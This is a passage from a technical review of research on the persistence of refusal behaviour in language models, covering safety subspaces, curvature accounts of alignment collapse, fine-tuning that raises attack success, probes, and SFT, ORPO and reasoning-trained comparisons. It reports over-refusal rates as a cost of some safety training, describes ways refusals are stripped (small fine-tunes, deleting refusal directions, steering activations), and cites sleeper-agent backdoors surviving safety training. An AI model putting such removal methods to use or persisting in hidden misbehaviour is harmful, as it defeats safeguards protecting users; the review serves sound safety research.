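Suppose a harmless and a harmful cloud of points lie on a plane. Horizontally, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Vertically, both have a standard deviation of 1, but the harmless cloud is centred at −3 and the harmful one at +3. Each cloud's energy is 100 along the horizontal axis and 10 along the vertical (3² for the height of the centre plus 1 for the spread), so the horizontal axis accounts for 91% of the total. With a threshold of 90%, the horizontal axis is therefore the only main direction for both clouds, and their overlap is a perfect 1. Yet a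 horizontal line at height 0 separates them almost without error, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (0, 6), which points along the vertical axis, where the clouds differ.

Some methods for finding a safety subspace add this minor axis by hand. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of models that screen requests for harm, first subtracts each group's average activation, which removes the difference between the groups. It then adds back up to 32 copies of that difference, each multiplied by five, so that the difference outweighs the variation within the groups. A subspace found this way does contain information about harm, but its prominence comes from the method.

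Ponkshe and colleagues accept that deleting or adding a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they deny that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. A subspace can be low-dimensional without being specific to safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and that the gradient from a single example closely matches the average over a batch. Refusal examples evidently push the weights in much the same direction, but mathematics problems may push them that way too.

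### Sharp directions and drift

Fine-tuning on harmless data quite often weakens refusal, though it ought not to if it changes the weights only in directions that don't affect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of this reasoning in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If safety is sensitive to 100 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, a random update would put about one part in 30 million of its squared length into them. Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the loss causes the weakening seen in practice.

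They measure the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. For a small change δ in the weights, this is approximately

½ δᵀ F δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each direction of change affects the model's answers. A direction is sharp if a small step along it has a large effect. With a curvature of 100, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5. With a curvature of 0.01, the same step costs 0.00005.

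The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The model starts out giving exactly the ideal distribution of answers. (An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the loss near the starting point.)
- Nearly all of the curvature for safety lies in a few sharp directions.
- The new task at first pushes the weights almost at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards them with at least a certain strength, γ.
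- The losses are smooth, and training moves in infinitely small steps. The result covers only the early part of training.

If the sharp directions themselves turn as the weights change, they must also turn slowly compared with γ.

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a time t, the weights have moved by

δ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

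By assumption, the first term barely moves the weights along the sharp directions. The second term moves them along these directions by an amount that grows as γt². Since the damage depends on the square of this movement, it should grow as γ²t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden collapse.

The published proof doesn't quite establish this. The formula ½ δᵀFδ is an approximation whose error can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. That distance is proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1). The loss of safety, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only if the path bends in the way they assume. They did not measure the bending in any model, because doing so would have taken too much computation.

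Their experiments, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, test other parts of the account. The estimated curvature was concentrated in few directions, though an estimate from 100 example answers cannot find more than 100 curved directions. They also scored how far each completed weight change extended into the sharp directions. With one exception, the score distinguished damaging datasets from harmless ones when they trained all the weights. It did not clearly distinguish them with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains small added matrices. Even where the score worked, it shows only that the weights ended up in sharp directions. The weights could have moved that way from the first step, without their path bending.

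There is also evidence against the idea that alignment produces sharp curvature. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additional SFT on refusals and measured the curvature before and after. Before this training, curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions, with the leading directions holding 49% of the measured total against 27%. But the training reduced the curvature for refusals about a hundredfold across most of the network. Later fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised it again in the last layers. In one MLP matrix of the final layer it rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold in a similar test with science questions.

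Guo and colleagues infer that refusal depends on a fragile route from the recognition of harm to the output, and that ordinary training disrupts this route in the last layers. But their curvature figures come from the gradients of refusal answers, which, as the analysis by Lyu and colleagues implies, shrink when the model already gives the answer a probability near 1. Training on refusals would therefore lower the measured curvature just by making refusals likely, and later training would raise it again by making them less likely. The rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues add that copying the final layer's activation from the safer model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. But copying that activation also copies the safer model's prediction, so it would restore the refusal wherever in the network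 the damage had occurred.

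## What further training removes and what it leaves

Researchers can measure how much further training it takes to remove a safety behaviour by testing a model at intervals during that training and plotting how often it still refuses harmful requests against the amount of training. They can summarise the curve by the number of training examples after which the model answers half of all harmful requests, but this number doesn't show whether refusals declined steadily or collapsed suddenly.

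Researchers usually measure training in examples or steps. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead plots a safety reward against the drift in the model's outputs, measured as KL divergence. The choice of measure can change which model looks more robust. If 100 examples barely alter one model's outputs and greatly alter another's, the first will do better on a plot against examples, even if both stop refusing after the same amount of drift.

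### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues largely removed the safety behaviour of Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo by training them on 100 or fewer harmful examples. Developers use thousands or millions of examples to instil that behaviour. Training on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened it, though less. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might work against harmlessness. In 2024, He and colleagues linked the damage from ordinary data to examples that resemble harmful ones.

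Newer open models have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They did the same to versions that had received extra safety training. Attack success rates rose from 0–7.3% to 59.6–85.7%. The extra safety training did not reliably protect the models. The Llama version with 256 additional safety examples ended up less safe than the standard model, and only the version with about 10,000 did better. When Guo and colleagues used He's method to choose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, the Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Examples that resemble harmful ones therefore make the damage worse, but it also happens without them.

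How much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal depends heavily on the type of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used five harmless datasets to produce 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Nearly all of these had been trained on general instructions or coding instructions. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, although the mathematics problems raised the share of harmful requests answered by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of how easily fine-tuning removes refusal.

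Models in use may be trained several times. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on coding, German summarisation and science questions in all six possible orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with an attack success rate of 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order. Gemma-2-9B went from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%. The rate can also fall with further training. In one order, Mistral-7B's fell from 72.9% after the second task to 57.9% after the third. When this happens, no single number of training examples marks the point at which safety behaviour is removed.

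### Deletion and disconnection

Further training that stops a model from refusing may remove its ability to recognise harm, or may only disconnect that ability from its answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these happens in three models used for writing code: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. After training on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97% to 98.5% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Yet linear probes on the last token of the prompt still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, with an AUROC above 0.97 in late layers.

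Tian and colleagues caution that they trained a new probe for each model. Their result shows that a linear probe could still read the information, but does not prove that the original safety mechanism was unchanged. If fine-tuning had moved the information from one direction to another, a new probe would find it, but later layers that relied on the old direction would not.

Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on each original model and applying them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The ratio of the separation after fine-tuning to the separation before it is 1 if the separation has not changed.

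At the last token of the request, this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the median ratio was 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. The drift was greatest for the requests that the model went on to answer.

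Some of this change is unrelated to harm. A probe for whether a request was long or short also got worse just before the answer, falling to 0.58 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the rest. New harmfulness probes at that position still reached only 0.67, so the signal had not merely been rearranged. The nearly perfect result at the end of the request also depends partly on the test data. On requests from other sources, the original probes were less accurate to begin with, and the ratio fell to a median of 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals.

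This is good evidence that the models can still recognise harm. However, as Cao and colleagues note, base models also represent harmfulness, so the surviving signal may come from pretraining. If safety training added only the link from recognition to refusal, as Lazar's view allows, fine-tuning may have deleted everything safety training added, leaving the recognition intact but disconnected from refusal.

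The internal change came before most of the change in behaviour. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median ratio before the answer had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then harmful answers had risen by a median of 9 points, compared with 22 at the end. A threshold like the one in the four-layer example could cause this delay. The study shows that the signal and the refusals declined together, but not that one caused the other.

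Harmful training can also leave the opening of a refusal in place and remove the rest. Tian and colleagues examined 100 requests for which a fine-tuned Qwen model had at least a 0.6 probability of opening with a refusal. In 74 cases, the model went on to produce harmful content. Base models usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so this training must have changed more than the first few tokens.

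### How easily refusals return

If fine-tuning disconnects refusal without erasing it, a little safety training should restore it. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) also reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat started refusing again after training on 10 safety examples.

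To tell whether anything survived, we need to compare how many examples the damaged model needs to relearn refusal with how many a similar model that never had it needs to learn it. If the damaged model needs 10 and the other needs 100, the damaged model has kept something that reduces the number of examples by 90%. If both need 10, the damaged model may just be learning refusal from scratch, even though it recovered quickly.

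Guo and colleagues also started the fine-tuned models' answers with a refusal phrase, which lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They infer that fine-tuning had not erased the relevant representations. But the same method made base models much safer in the 2024 study of token depth, so it works even in models that have had no safety training.

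It is also unclear where in the network the damage happens. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers, for the geometric reasons discussed earlier. But in *Spurious Forgetting*, freezing the first six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced attack success after harmful training from 99.8% to 1.2%, whereas freezing only the first three left it at 79.6%. If the damage were confined to the last layers, freezing the early ones should have made little difference. However, freezing any layers limits how much the model can change, so a fair test would also freeze six late layers.

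Developers can instead mix safety examples into the later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 such examples, of which 350 were refusals of harmful requests and the rest were helpful answers to harmless ones. When Llama learned to imitate these answers, its average attack success rate after three tasks was 1.2%, compared with 38.3% without the examples. The examples also raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9% on one test.

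This extra training also seems to have changed how the model refuses. Deleting the refusal direction removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama model, but after training with the safety examples, deleting the new model's own refusal direction removed only 6%. The researchers computed the direction at one fixed layer, so refusal may have come to depend on a direction they did not test. The model was trained to imitate answers, without preference pairs or a step of reasoning before the decision. If the result holds for other directions, a model can learn refusals that survive this kind of deletion from imitation alone.

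### Is refusal unusually easy to lose?

Neural networks forget many things when they learn something new. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of this forgetting, with safety as the first task and the user's data as the second. The ease of removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that safety training is shallow, though people often infer this. To show that refusals are unusually easy to remove, researchers would have to compare them with another skill under the same training.

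The table shows one comparison, from Guo and colleagues, for the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. MMLU tests general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Measure and training method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| MMLU accuracy, all weights | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
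| Attack success, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| MMLU accuracy, LoRA | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

When all the weights were trained, 100 examples removed about 31% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, and 5,000 removed 93%. Refusal disappeared faster and had probably reached its lowest level after 100 examples, since the model then answered harmful requests about as often as base models do. With LoRA, refusal persisted after 100 examples but was much weaker after 5,000, while knowledge barely declined.

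MMLU is a poorly matched comparison, because models acquire general knowledge from vast amounts of text and learn to refuse later, from far fewer examples. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained models on a specific task before giving them the 100 Alpaca examples. Training Llama on science questions gave it no new skill to lose, since its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.9%. Qwen's results on news articles are more useful, because training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4. The Alpaca examples then removed 1.5 of those 7.3 points. The same examples raised attack success from zero to about 70% in the Qwen versions with extra safety training.

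The sequences studied by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado support the same conclusion. Llama's coding score rose from 7.3 to 52.8, and its newly learned tasks lost an average of at most 2.3 points during later training. Attack success rose by an average of 27.7 points over the same sequences. The new tasks had an advantage, because each went through at most two later rounds of training, while refusal went through three. Refusal therefore seems easier to lose than the other skills tested, though there are few well-matched comparisons.

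Even if a behaviour were unusually easy to remove, that would not show that it occupies a small part of the network. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for factual recall in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw A again, and later declined slowly.

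Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that moved all the old facts' representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. Suppose the correct answer to an old question has a score of 5 and the best competing answer from the new material has a score of 3. A shift that adds 4 to every new answer's score makes the model get this question wrong, along with many others, but leaves the differences between the old facts intact. When the researchers subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update, so one simple change can hide many separately stored facts.

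Refusals may not disappear in the same way. A shift common to all requests would move harmful and harmless ones together, but Cao and colleagues found that only the harmful ones moved. Still, the facts are enough to show that being easy to remove doesn't make a behaviour shallow.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Some kinds of training may make good behaviour harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) defines 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model generated realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and education, along with criteria for judging each answer. The researchers then trained a model by reinforcement learning, with 5% of the data used to reward the traits and the other 95% drawn from the usual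 mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual mixture alone.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When the 5% covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. The gains depended on the reward, since none of the ten evaluations the researchers checked improved significantly when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness.

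The trait-trained model also refused more often than the comparison model, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday conversations. These extra refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

To test persistence, Jagadeesh and colleagues first used prompts that steered the models towards bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25, and the trait-trained model's fell by 0.12. They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Earlier research had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The table shows how far scores fell.

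| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On HealthBench, which measures the behaviour that the bad advice targets, the trait-trained model lost nearly as much as the other model. The models differed more in how far the damage spread to other behaviour. The test covers only one amount of harmful training, so it can't show whether trait training prevents that spread or only delays it.

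Jagadeesh and colleagues point out a serious confound in the fine-tuning test. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any large amount of such training might produce the same persistence, whether or not it rewarded beneficial traits. The prompting test did use the comparison model with equal training, but it measured resistance to prompts rather than to further training.

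The researchers speculate that a few steps of SFT bring out a model's character only shallowly, while reinforcement learning can entrench it. They measure entrenchment by how widely a behaviour generalises and how well it persists, so the term restates the result rather than explaining it. Their method rewards answers for their quality, which makes it closer to preference optimisation than to training on written reasons. If the persistence held up against a properly matched model, it would count against the claim that such training leaves only a thin, easily removed layer. The best-known evidence that reasoning adds persistence concerns bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that deliberately trained misbehaviour survived later safety training best in models that had learned to reason about it.

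## Supervised, preference and reasoning training compared on the same models

Released chat models differ in their data and in the order of their training, so we learn little about any one training method by comparing them. For a fairer comparison, Nguyen and colleagues trained three copies each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, one by SFT, one by reasoning-augmented fine-tuning and one by ORPO. They updated all the weights each time and examined the copies in the same way.

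The SFT copies learned from 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 harmful requests with refusals. The reasoning-trained copies learned from the same requests, with written reasoning before each answer. That reasoning came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-4o each request with its finished answer and asked for the reasoning that led from one to the other. Because GPT-4o had the answer when it wrote the reasoning, a model trained on these examples could still learn the shortcut of writing reasoning to match a verdict already chosen.

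ORPO also needs a rejected answer for each request, so the ORPO copies learned from a different dataset containing 11,179 requests with paired answers. The safety data for all three methods came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers.

### What ORPO adds to imitation

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the preferred answers in a preference dataset and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. The SFT loss rewards the model for imitating the examples but does not discourage bad answers that sound similar, so they added a penalty to the loss to counter this effect.

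For an answer y of m tokens, ORPO first averages the log-probabilities of the tokens:

log P(y | x) = (1/m) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

P is therefore a typical probability per token. The odds of the answer are

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

and the loss for one pair is

loss = L_SFT − λ × log σ(log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)])

where L_SFT is the imitation loss on the preferred answer and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose P is 0.5 for both answers at first. The odds ratio is 1 and the penalty, before weighting, is 0.69. If training moves the two values to 0.8 and 0.2, the odds become 4 and 0.25, the ratio is 16 and the penalty falls to 0.06. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so in this example the penalty starts at about 0.07 and the imitation loss, measured per token, at 0.69. Most of the loss is still imitation.

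ORPO can also gain less than DPO from changing only the opening of an answer. In the earlier DPO example, changing the openings of two answers cut the weight on further updates from 0.5 to about 0.15. The corresponding weight in ORPO's penalty is 1/(1 + odds ratio). If both answers are 200 tokens long and P starts at 0.5, the same change lowers this weight only to about 0.46, because ORPO averages over all the tokens. Results for ORPO may therefore not hold for DPO or RLHF.

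### Attack success and over-refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, 420 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, most of them also disguised, and 250 harmless requests from XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
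| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base model) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Reasoning-augmented | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base model) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning-augmented | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base model) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
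| | Reasoning-augmented | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning training for Qwen on StrongREJECT is well within the margin of error. This counts against the half of the hypothesis that concerns preference optimisation, at least as far as persistence under adversarial prompting goes. Nor did ORPO achieve it just by refusing more of everything, since it over-refused less than SFT in all three models. (A summary in the study's appendix credits reasoning training with the strongest reduction in attack success, which contradicts these figures.)

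Reasoning training did much better than SFT on StrongREJECT in Llama and Gemma, but on WildJailbreak its advantage was clear only in Gemma. Its best result is Gemma's over-refusal rate of 0.8%, which suggests that the reasoning-trained Gemma was much better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Reasoning training showed no such clear advantage over ORPO in the other two models. The over-refusal figures come from matching stock phrases, which could miss refusals in unusual wording.

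Some of the low attack success may reflect damage to the models. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, the Llama copies scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after reasoning training and 28.5% after ORPO, the last of which is little better than guessing. A model that can barely answer ordinary questions may fail to write a usable harmful answer, and a safety classifier would count that failure as safe. Such damage can't explain ORPO's lead over reasoning training in Gemma, where the ORPO copy scored slightly higher on MMLU than the reasoning-trained copy.

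### How the refusal directions differ

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer of each model. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from the reasoning-trained copy. In Gemma, the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers. Reasoning training evidently changed how the models represent refusal, which fits the hypothesis, but a different direction does not necessarily mean that the mechanism is more widely spread or harder to remove. The similarity between SFT and ORPO is also unsurprising because ORPO's loss contains the SFT loss.

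The strength of the direction gives better support to the claim about reasons. Strength here is the length of the direction divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. In the SFT and ORPO copies of Llama and Qwen, it peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. In the reasoning-trained copies, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak, as one would expect if many layers each added a little. Gemma fit this pattern less neatly. Its ORPO direction was strongest in late layers, and its reasoning-trained copy had two separate groups of layers where the direction was strong.

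The direction's relative strength can fall even as its length grows. If the direction has length 10 where the average activation has length 100, its relative strength is 0.10. If it grows to length 12 a few layers later, where the average activation has length 150, its relative strength falls to 0.08. The measure is also correlational, so it can't show which layers refusal depends on.

Answer format may also explain some of the difference. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen copies began their answers by assessing the request, whether or not it was harmful. They did not yet need to prepare a refusal when they finished reading the request, so a weaker or later signal would be natural. This explanation fits Llama less well, because its reasoning-trained copy did not always write out its reasoning, especially for direct harmful requests.

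### Which parts carry the refusal

To find the parts that refusal depends on, Nguyen and colleagues copied activations from runs on harmless requests into runs on harmful ones. Let s be the model's score for the likeliest refusal token minus its score for the likeliest compliance token. The effect of copying one part is

effect = (s_patched − s_harmful) / (s_harmless − s_harmful)

Suppose s is 4 on the harmful request and −6 on the harmless one. If copying one part's activation from the harmless run into the harmful run lowers s to 1, the effect is 0.3. An effect of 1 means the copy fully reproduces the harmless run's preference. Parts with a positive effect support refusal, and those with a negative effect suppress it.

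| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | An attention head in layer 30 stands out (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effects are diffuse across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All parts have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven: MLPs reach −0.44 and +0.25, heads stay between −0.09 and +0.08 | All parts have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | The MLP in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | The MLP in layer 32 supports refusal (+0.48); the strongest head reaches +0.19 |

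At this level, the results mostly contradict the hypothesis. The preference-trained copies of Llama and Gemma had the more evenly spread effects, and reasoning training produced the most concentrated result, in Llama's layer 31. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test requests, the ranking of parts was also most stable in the reasoning-trained copy of every model. In Gemma, its average correlation with the original ranking was 0.93, compared with 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. A ranking tends to be more stable when a few parts clearly stand out than when many matter about equally.

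However, the study tested only the MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects and the five attention heads that a quick approximation ranked highest. "Diffuse" and "uniform" therefore describe only these few parts, which are mostly late in the network. Llama's layer 31 is at or near the end, so its MLP may only output a result that many earlier parts helped to produce.

The mechanism in Gemma could be fragile even though its effects are spread evenly. If ten parts each have an effect of at least 0.24, the effects add up to at least 2.4, whereas separate contributions would normally add up to about 1. So disturbing one part probably also disturbs what others do, and parts that depend on each other in this way can't serve as backups.

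The study's closest test of removing refusal was an attempt to reduce over-refusal in the ORPO copy of Gemma. Pushing the model's activations away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on a sample of WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. This is some evidence that preference-trained safety behaviour can survive this kind of intervention, though a stronger push might have had more effect. The researchers did not push the reasoning-trained copies away from refusal, so we can't compare how easily refusal can be removed after each kind of training. When they pushed those copies towards refusal, attack success fell from 36.0% to 17.2% in Gemma but only from 32.4% to 30.8% in Qwen.

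### What else differed between the models

Only SFT and reasoning training used the same data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparison as holding the training data fixed. The ORPO data had nearly three times as many safety requests and apparently none of the 16,000 ordinary instructions. This may partly explain ORPO's low attack success and its internal differences from the other two methods. Reasoning training and SFT can be compared more reliably. In that comparison, Llama's refusals came to depend on one MLP and Gemma's even pattern became uneven.

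The study also covers only one size of each model and never measures how much further training it takes to remove refusal from any of them. Its measurements are somewhat noisy. Between two runs of the same ORPO copy of Gemma under matched conditions, the model's responses to 18 of 256 harmless requests (7%) changed from refusal to compliance.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that ORPO is a poor stand-in for preference optimisation in general. The study used six methods to teach harmless new tasks to chat models that already refused harmful requests. With little training, the choice of method hardly affected safety. With more, attack success rose fastest under SFT and DPO and stayed lowest under ORPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on school mathematics, attack success averaged over all amounts of training was 8.5% with SFT, 9.1%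 with DPO and 6.8% with ORPO. On the other three datasets, the differences between methods were within the margin of error. The study measured only behaviour, but by that measure DPO was closer to SFT than to ORPO.

### Preferences and reasons together

Hu and colleagues trained models on both preferences and reasoning, the combination missing from the main comparison, but they measured only the models' behaviour. Their method, alignment-weighted DPO, splits each answer into its reasoning and its final response and applies a separate DPO loss to each. The loss gets more weight for the part that differs more in harmfulness between the preferred and rejected answers. If the reasoning differs by 0.2 on the judge's scale and the response by 0.6, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

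The table shows average attack success on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests in many categories, in plain and disguised forms.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| SFT on reasoned refusals | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| SFT on refusals, then DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| SFT on reasoned refusals, then weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

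Adding preferences did more than adding reasons in three of the four models, and using both worked best in all four. The DPO runs used different preference data, and Hu and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so some of these models may simply refuse more often. Still, as in the ORPO results, preference optimisation made models more resistant to disguised requests, which would be surprising if it added only a fragile topic filter.

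Training on written reasoning lowered attack success even when the data contained no refusals. Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 33.6% after SFT on ordinary instructions, and 16.4% when written reasoning was added to the same instructions. But GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning, was instructed to include an explanation of why each harmless request was safe, so Llama was also practising safety assessment. General reasoning ability is not enough, since Phi-4-Reasoning, a strong reasoning model, had an attack success rate of 47.2%.

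### Does refusal use the model's reasoning?

Hu and colleagues also tried to show that refusals in ordinary chat models do not depend on reasoning. To find attention heads that matter for reasoning, they trained a probe on each head to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They then disabled 10% of the heads in the first 11 layers, choosing those with the most accurate probes. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, that is about 35 of the model's 1,024 heads.

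| Model | CommonsenseQA accuracy, before | After | Safe answers to harmful requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Reasoning got much worse, but safety hardly changed. The researchers conclude that current safety training is superficial and does not rely on deep reasoning. This result supports the hypothesis's account of ordinary safety training, but the experiment has several weaknesses.

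Refusing these requests is a much easier task than answering the questions. Hu and colleagues report that probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly 100% accuracy from the earliest layers, whereas the reasoning probes rose above 60% only in later layers. A damaged model may still manage an easy task when it can no longer do a hard one, even if both tasks use the same parts of the model. The harmful requests were also direct, and the models almost always handled them safely, so the test could not show whether reasoning helps with difficult cases. Because the researchers counted safe answers rather than refusals, a damaged model could also score well by writing something useless.

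It is also doubtful whether the disabled heads are specifically reasoning heads. In the first 11 layers, the reasoning probes performed at about chance. Each was tested on roughly 300 examples, so with hundreds of heads, some would reach 55% by luck. The study does not compare the damage with the effect of disabling the same number of random heads. If the heads have a particular purpose, it may be recalling everyday facts or comparing an answer with a question. The experiment does not connect them with weighing moral reasons, the kind of reasoning the hypothesis is about.

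Hu and colleagues did not disable these heads in their own reasoning-trained models. If doing so had reduced both safety and reasoning, that would have been good evidence that the training had connected the two. When they prompted one of those models to skip its written reasoning, average attack success rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also suggests that the model's safety did not depend much on writing out its reasons.

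### Training on reasons without refusals

A typical safety training example begins with a stock refusal and then explains it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the refusal from the explanation. They trained four base models by SFT on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how often the trained Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmless requests from XSTest and harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

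| Answers to harmful requests in training | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

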